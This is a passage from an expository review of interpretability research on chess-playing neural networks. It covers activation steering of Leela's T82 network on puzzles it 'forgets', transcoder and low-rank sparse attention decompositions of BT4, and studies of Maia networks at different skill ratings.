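Sandmann and colleagues then intervened on this preference. They calculated how the final policy's preference for a concept would respond to a small change in each activation at a given layer. Averaging over all 64 squares and 10,000 ordinary positions gives a single direction v of 768 numbers for each concept and layer. They scaled v to length 1 and added it to the activations at every square:

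h′ = h + α · L · v

L is the average length of the activation vectors at that layer, and α sets the strength (it is unrelated to the α in the rescaling formula). At α = −0.5, every square gets a push away from the concept that is half as long as a typical activation vector. The push is the same in every position.

Steering T82 at layer 13 to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats worked best, raising the share of general puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. To avoid choosing a setting that worked by luck, Sandmann and colleagues selected the steering strength on a random half of the puzzles, measured the result on the other half, and repeated this 200 times. When they also selected the concept and layer this way, the share solved was 92.3%, and the selected concept was always one of the four related to safety.

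They then took the large set of forgotten puzzles, removed the few that also appear in the general set, and applied the best setting to the rest. It recovered 71.7% of those remaining puzzles.

### Removing an override or adding aggression

Steering causes T82 to solve more puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues take this recovery as causal evidence that safety priors override solutions the network has already computed. But puzzles reward sacrifices and forcing moves, so making the network more aggressive in general would help even if nothing specific had suppressed the solution.

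The results on the general puzzles make this a serious possibility. Steering recovers 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles there, but it also solves 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. These percentages imply that, of the 519 puzzles T82 gains, about 280 were forgotten and about 240 had never been solved at any layer. Nearly half of the gain therefore involves no lost solution that the lens can detect. The recovery rate is higher for forgotten puzzles, but we would expect that under either explanation, because a move that ranked first at an earlier layer is probably already close to the top.

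Steering makes T82 fail 129 of the puzzles it had solved (1.5%) and solve about 45% of those it had failed. If steering made T82 sacrifice pieces indiscriminately, we would expect more new failures. But most of the solved puzzles may also have forcing solutions, so they aren't a very demanding test.

Sandmann and colleagues also tried 50 random directions, choosing the best strength for each in the same way, and the safety-related directions did much better than the random average. This rules out that any disturbance of layer 13 would shift the network's choice. It doesn't show whether the safety-related directions remove an override or make the network favor attack in general, since a random direction does neither.

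Another control comes closer to doing so. A concept such as "opponent's threats" might just be an indirect label for captures or checks. Sandmann and colleagues measured how well each of 31 Stockfish concepts distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from the other candidates. Concepts that do this better also tend to steer better, with correlations of around 0.4. Three of the four safety-related concepts still steer better than this relationship predicts, the opponent's threats by the most and the player's own king safety only slightly. So a preference for certain types of move explains part of the effect, but probably not all.

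The most specific evidence for an override comes from steering at layer 2 towards exposing the opponent's king. This steering solves 92.1% of the general puzzles, nearly as many as the best late setting, and loses 186. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that it recovers, the readouts stay close to normal through the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the gain in the solution's log odds appears in the final layer. If the steering made the attacking move look better throughout the network, the readouts should differ from normal soon after layer 2. The steering therefore mostly weakens whatever the final layer does to the solution.

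Selection matters even here, because these are the puzzles where steering worked, so the final layer can't have replaced the solution as the top move in any of them. Still, the late timing is hard to explain as luck, and it makes a final-layer override more plausible than the solve rates alone do.

Sandmann and colleagues do not report results on puzzles where a tempting sacrifice fails and a quiet move wins, which would make a better test. If steering did not worsen T82's play on these puzzles, it would be removing a bias that only interferes with sound calculation. If T82 began to play the failed sacrifices, steering would only have replaced one bias with another. They also do not report games by the steered network, which would help because most positions in a game contain no winning sacrifice.

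They acknowledge that they can't say how the network implements the supposed prior. Most solutions disappear in the final feed-forward network, but nobody has identified the parts of it that favour safe moves. They also acknowledge that Stockfish's terms are only proxies for whatever T82 represents, and that they ran the causal experiments on only one network.

### What training would have asked for

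The search that T82 learned to imitate might itself prefer the quiet move. T82 would then be imitating the search correctly, and the training objective would be at fault for the forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the self-play search on each forgotten puzzle with the original training run's settings.

On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the solution, which was its most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the search would have given the network the right answer to learn from. Sandmann and colleagues think the positions probably never came up, and that T82 applies a preference that is sensible in ordinary games to rare positions where it is wrong.

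In 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, the layer-13 readout is closer to this training target than the final output is. These puzzles are in the set because the final output is wrong, so this figure alone doesn't show that the last layer generally makes the output worse. In the solved puzzles, layer 13 is closer in only 7.3%. Across both sets, the final output is closer about three quarters of the time.

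The same trade-off appears in the full engine. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela on the forgotten puzzles with its normal policy and with the policy from layer 13, keeping the value output the same. The table shows the share of puzzles where the engine played the solution's first move, by the number of nodes (roughly, positions) the search could examine.

| Policy | 1 node | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
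|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0.0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |

With one node, the engine plays the policy's top move, so the final layer scores zero by definition. With eight nodes, it finds more than half of the solutions. The final policy still gives the solution a median probability of 15.9%, enough for the search to try it early, and the value output usually rates the position as winning once the move is played. On the solved puzzles, the layer-13 policy starts at 76.7% and reaches 99.6% with 32 nodes. The last layer can therefore help or hurt the network a lot without search, but it matters much less when the engine has time to search.

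### From a mechanism to a move

T82 doesn't always play a winning sacrifice when the right information reaches the 1st move's target square, although the look-ahead experiments might suggest that it does. The forgotten puzzles are counterexamples, whatever the reason for the final layer's preference. A wrong move therefore doesn't show that the network failed to look ahead.

Sandmann and colleagues point to similar findings in language models. Halawi and colleagues (2024), for example, found that when a prompt contains false examples, the correct answer can be readable at a model's intermediate layers but missing from its output. A language model that answers without search has no equivalent of Leela's engine to recover the lost answer.

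To predict a move from a mechanism, one would need to know how much the mechanism raises the move's probability and what lowers it. In the mate-in-two example, removing the L12H12 weight lowers the final probability of Qxf1+ from 5.8% to 1.0%, so the weight contributes about 1.8 to the move's log odds. Those log odds fall by 4.8 between the layer-12 readout and the final output.

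## Breaking Leela's computation into interpretable features

Patching a square or removing an attention head tests one part of the network that a researcher has already chosen. Lin and colleagues tried to break down the whole computation of BT4, Leela's newer network, into small units called features, so they could trace a decision from the input to the chosen move.

### Why neurons are hard to interpret

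The obvious units in a feed-forward network are its neurons, each of which produces one number per square. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of language models, neurons are hard to interpret because their outputs are rarely zero and they often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons.

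Suppose two neurons represent a pin as (1, 0), a fork as (0, 1) and a passed pawn as (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron responds to pins and passed pawns, and the second to forks and passed pawns, so neither has a single meaning. But if the three concepts rarely occur on the same square, we can still tell them apart. We would read (0.7, 0.7) as a passed pawn, because that is a simpler explanation than a weak pin plus a weak fork.

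Sparse autoencoders look for such explanations automatically. In symbols, they write a layer's activations x as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

where each d is a fixed direction, each f says how active that feature is, and training keeps most of the f's at zero. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained autoencoders like this on the sixth layer of language models that play chess and Othello. The features recovered facts about the board, such as where the pieces stand. In the same year, *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* applied the method to Leela and found interpretable features connected with its plans.

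These autoencoders describe what a layer contains, but not how the network computed it. A feature usually combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which makes it impractical to trace one feature back to earlier ones. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, therefore trained a sparse substitute for the feed-forward network itself. A transcoder takes the same input x as the original and tries to predict its output y:

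z = TopK(W x + b)

ŷ = W′ z + b′

TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. BT4 has 1,024 activations for each square. Lin and colleagues gave each layer's transcoder 16,384 features and let 30 of them be active on each square.

### Features for attention

Attention heads have a similar problem. One head may do several jobs, and several heads may share one. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced a language model's heads with thousands of much simpler ones, of which only a few are active at a time. They call this low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. An ordinary head copies many numbers from one place to another, but a Lorsa feature copies only one. Its activation at square *i* is

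zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (w · xⱼ)

where Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from square *j*, and w · xⱼ is the single number the feature reads there. The sum shows how much each square contributed. If a feature is active at h7 and nearly all of its activation comes from d3, it is probably carrying information about the piece on d3.

He et al. found that about a quarter of their learned units were spread over more than one original head. In an arithmetic example, "36+62=", three units pick up the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to final digits 4 to 6, and one to final digits 6 to 8, so only 36 fits all three.

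Lin and colleagues fitted both kinds of replacement to all 15 layers of BT4. They believe this is the first such decomposition to cover both the attention and the feed-forward layers of a transformer.

### How much the replacements miss

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes such replacement networks as a proxy for the model, so it matters how closely they match it. Lin and colleagues report that, for every module, the average size of the error is below 30% of the average size of the original output, and the replacement explains more than 60% of the variance in that output. The second measure is stricter because it excludes the average output, which a constant could reproduce. In the worst module, up to 40% of the variance across positions and squares may be missing.

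The match is poorest for attention in the middle layers, where the patching experiments on T82 found the most evidence of look-ahead. Middle layers are also harder to reconstruct in language models, according to *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026).

Lin and colleagues don't report how well BT4 plays, or how many puzzles it solves, when the replacements run in place of the original modules. Small errors in 30 modules could add up to a very different choice of move. Their interventions avoid part of this problem because they change activations in the original BT4. But a trace made of features will leave out anything the features don't capture.

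### Ratings and rules

Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, judged whether the squares where a feature was most active had something in common. On a scale from 1 to 5, transcoder features averaged 4.15 for consistency, Lorsa features 3.73, and ordinary neurons 2.05. The players saw the Lorsa features without the squares that contributed to them, which probably lowered the score. Transcoder features also scored higher than neurons for complexity (2.25 against 1.45), so they weren't more consistent just because they were simpler. Lin and colleagues don't state how many features the players rated.

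They also wrote a rule in chess terms for each of 21 features and used a program to check it. A feature counts as active on a square when its activation is above 10% of its maximum. Precision is the share of the feature's active squares where the rule holds. Recall is the share of squares satisfying the rule on which the feature is active.

| What the rule tests | Layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
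| Opponent's knight | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Squares the player's bishop can reach | 8 | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Target square of the network's top move | 14 | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Square where the player's queen or rook can give check | 13 | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Player's rook or queen exposed to a skewer | 3 | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| Squares of the same colour as the player's king | 7 | 100% | 8.6% |
| Source square of the network's top move | 14 | 88.0% | 1.7% |

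The king's-colour feature shows why a rule with high precision but low recall can be a poor explanation of a feature. The feature is active only on squares of the king's colour, but it is inactive on more than 90% of those squares. Its activation must also depend on something the rule leaves out.

Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to feature splitting, where several features each cover part of a broader concept. That is plausible, but it would mean that a feature's label describes the whole group and omits what distinguishes that feature from the others.

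Precision also means little without knowing how often the rule holds by chance. Half of all squares are the same colour as the king's square, so a feature that activates at random would score 50%. A precision of 71.5% for skewers is more impressive because skewers are rare.

Some labels are more specific than their rules. Lin and colleagues call the fourth feature in the table a "checkmate target", but its rule only tests for check. They also chose the 21 features as interpretable examples from about 490,000 (16,384 in each of 30 modules), so the table doesn't show what share of BT4's computation we can describe in chess terms.

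### From features to a pathway

To find out which features matter for a move, Lin and colleagues remove each active feature in turn by subtracting its contribution from BT4's activations:

effect on move m = P(m) after removal − P(m) before

A position has 57,600 active features if we count each square separately (30 per square, 64 squares, 30 modules). In the case studies, Lin and colleagues keep the 200 with the most influence. They then remove each of these again and measure the relative change in every later one:

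effect on feature g = (activation of g after removal − before) / before

They connect two features if this effect exceeds 10%, and call the resulting graph a reasoning pathway. They also check that doubling or halving the change to a feature roughly doubles or halves its effect on the move's probability, so removing features fully shouldn't distort the ranking much.

Lin and colleagues also analyze the running example, 1. Ng6+ hxg6 2. Rh4#. In the pathway for Ng6+, features for a rook attack are active at h4, and a Lorsa feature in layer 14 carries information from there to g6. Jenner and colleagues found the same connection in T82 with attention head L12H12, so this is some evidence that look-ahead also exists in the newer network. But it is only one position, and Lin and colleagues don't report how blocking the transfer affects Ng6+.

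### A missed mate in one

The main example is a mistake by BT4. White can mate at once with Qxh7, supported by a bishop on d3, but BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the pawn capture fxg7+ (35.8%) and only slightly more than the queen capture Qxd7 (26.1%).

Three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information about the bishop from square d3 to square h7. Blocking that transfer in all three lowers the probability of Qxh7 from 28.8% to 23.4%, or by about 0.3 in log odds. Lin and colleagues also subtracted each feature's contribution twice, which lowered the probability to 0.7%. This larger drop is less informative, because subtracting the contribution twice reverses the feature's signal instead of just removing it.

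Mate also requires that nothing defends h7. Black has a rook on f7, but a black knight on g7 blocks its path. Lin and colleagues found a layer-0 feature, active at g7, that they interpret as marking the squares the rook defends along its rank. Copying its activation to h7 lowers BT4's probability for Qxh7 to 9.3%, a drop of about 1.4 in log odds, as it should if h7 were defended. It also switches off several later features for attacks on h7.

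It is less clear that BT4 uses this feature's inactivity at h7 to conclude that the square is undefended. The feature's recall is only 23.8%, so it is usually inactive on defended squares too. The printed rule also refers to the opponent's knight, while the label refers to a rook. This may be a misprint, or the feature might respond to knights that a rook defends, in which case it would be inactive on the h7 pawn whether or not the rook defended it.

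The explanation of the mistake itself involves White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate. When Lin and colleagues remove the pawn from the board, Qxh7 rises to 91.7%. Removing only the layer-0 feature that detects the pawn has almost the same effect:

| Move | Original | Without the pawn feature | Change in raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qxh7 (mates) | 28.8% | 90.6% | +1.49 |
| fxg7+ | 35.8% | 1.2% | −3.05 |
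| Qxd7 | 26.1% | 0.3% | −4.19 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 gives too much weight to defence. The pawn protects White's queen on h3 and shelters the king, so the network evaluates the position as secure and misses the immediate win. This resembles the safe-play explanation of T82's errors, although fxg7+ is a capture with check, not a quiet move.

The experiment shows that the pawn affects the choice, but it is weaker evidence for the proposed reason. Most of the change comes from the other two moves losing probability, and they may be worse moves without the pawn. If BT4 favored moving an unprotected queen, Qxd7 should also have gained probability, but it nearly disappeared.

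Lin and colleagues tested two of the proposed steps. Weakening a feature for queen exchanges, even at double strength, raised the probability of Qxh7 by only 3.6 percentage points. Making g7 look vulnerable to a rook lowered the probability of fxg7+ by 3.2 points. Removing the pawn feature raised Qxh7 by 62 points, so most of the pawn feature's effect must come through something other than these two steps. They also give no engine evaluation of fxg7+ and Qxd7. If both moves win easily, choosing the wrong one is a much smaller fault than overlooking a win.

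### Separate features for separate moves

The figures given earlier for Lin and colleagues' claim of parallel reasoning come from three measures that compare a position's two most probable moves. Path overlap is the share of influential features that the two moves have in common. Path cohesion is the average effect of earlier features on later ones for the same move, and path coupling is the average effect of one move's earlier features on the other move's later ones. Lin and colleagues call the reasoning parallel when overlap and coupling are low. The term doesn't imply that BT4 plays out several lines and compares the results.

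The overlap figures are hard to interpret because Lin and colleagues measure a feature's influence by the change in a move's probability, not in its raw score. Suppose two moves have probabilities of 60% and 40%, and removing a feature makes them 50% each. The first move loses 10 points, so the second must gain 10. Ranking features by the size of their effect would therefore give both moves the same list, while keeping only the features that support each move would give two lists with no features in common.

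Real positions have other legal moves, so neither extreme is exact. But when the top two moves are within 20 points of each other, the reported overlap is 8.4%, much closer to the second case. Part of the result may therefore come from the fact that probabilities must add up to 1, as in Cruz's experiment with two lines. Using raw scores would avoid this problem.

Cohesion and coupling measure effects between features, so this problem affects them only through the choice of features. The difference between them is therefore better evidence of separate computation. Some of this difference is still expected, because features for different moves tend to be on different squares. By the last layer, nearly all of the influence is on the move's source and target squares, as the policy head requires.

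### Skill levels in the Maia networks

Two other studies from 2026 use the Maia networks, which predict the move a human player would make. Both Maia-2 and Maia-3 take the player's rating as an input, so researchers can make the same network play better or worse without changing its weights.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) used positions where Maia-2 blunders at a low rating but finds the best move at a high one. Probes for 172 chess concepts were about 96% accurate at every rating, so the network seems to represent a threat equally well even when it plays a move that doesn't address it. At the lowest ratings, the network played the best move in 14.4% of new positions. Amplifying sparse-autoencoder features for the relevant concept raised this to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features. Lin and colleagues report no random control for the interventions in their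 main example.

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed each of the 128 attention heads in a small, 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3 and repeated this at 19 rating settings from 700 to 2500. For each move, he calculated the average depth of the heads that matter:

depth = Σ (layer × effect on the move's score) / Σ (effect on the move's score)

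If removing a head in layer 2 changes the score by 1 and removing a head in layer 6 changes it by 3, the depth is (2 × 1 + 6 × 3) / 4 = 5.

Litman tested an eight-layer network on forks that attack both the king and queen. The average depth rose at every step from the lowest rating to the highest, for a total of 0.88 layers for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. An early head, L2H8, contributed about the same amount at all ratings, while two later heads became four to eight times as important for knight forks.

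Blunders also shifted to deeper layers, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even though they became less probable as the rating rose, so greater confidence in the move can't be the whole explanation. Litman's results give little support for his comparison between the shift and the finding that human experts plan further ahead. Mates in one shifted 0.15 layers more than the best alternative move in the same position, and mates in three shifted 0.12 layers more. If the deeper layers were calculating longer lines, we would expect the larger shift for mates in three.

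### Has any feature turned out to be new?

None of these studies has identified a feature that is clearly new to chess theory. Lin and colleagues say their method can find features that match no predefined human concept. This is true in the sense that the training uses no labels, but all the features they explain have familiar descriptions, such as a bishop's reach or a threat of mate.

Monroe and colleagues come closer to an unselected sample. They trained a transcoder on two middle layers of Maia-3 and described the first 20 features of each, in arbitrary order. Of the 38 descriptions they print, six are "Not interpretable" and one is only partly interpretable. Others are narrow but easy to understand, such as an enemy knight attacked by the player's bishop and defended by an enemy bishop. Monroe and colleagues make the modest claim that some features represent "lesser-known patterns".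 Maia-3 was trained to predict human moves, so it is an unpromising place to look for ideas that humans lack.

BT4 is a better candidate for finding new concepts because its training data came from engine self-play. But Lin and colleagues trained the replacement layers on about 12.5 million positions from human games on Lichess, so an idea that BT4 uses mainly in positions people rarely reach may not get its own feature. Training the replacement layers on Leela's own games would be an easy way to improve the search for new concepts.

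Labelling can also filter out new concepts. Features that fit a known concept get its name, and the rest are classed as uninterpretable. A new concept would probably be among the uninterpretable features, along with noise and reconstruction error. Others may be missed because they were given a known label with low recall. If a feature labelled "skewer" is active in only a tenth of skewers, whatever distinguishes those skewers might be something players already know or something they have never noticed.

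A rule written in human terms can still express a new concept, because it can combine familiar terms in an unfamiliar way. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, had language models write rules that distinguish good positions from bad ones. One rule counts only the material in the rectangle from c3 to f6, which chess books don't teach. These rules describe positions rather than a network's features, but researchers could search in the same way for rules that predict a feature's activity.

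Press and Golubev also test each rule on positions that closely resemble the good ones but have lost the advantage. Many plausible rules fail this test. A similar test for BT4 would use pairs of nearly identical positions, only one of which activates a given feature. A rule that predicted which position activates the feature would explain much more of it than the current labels do. Researchers could then check whether strong players already know the idea.
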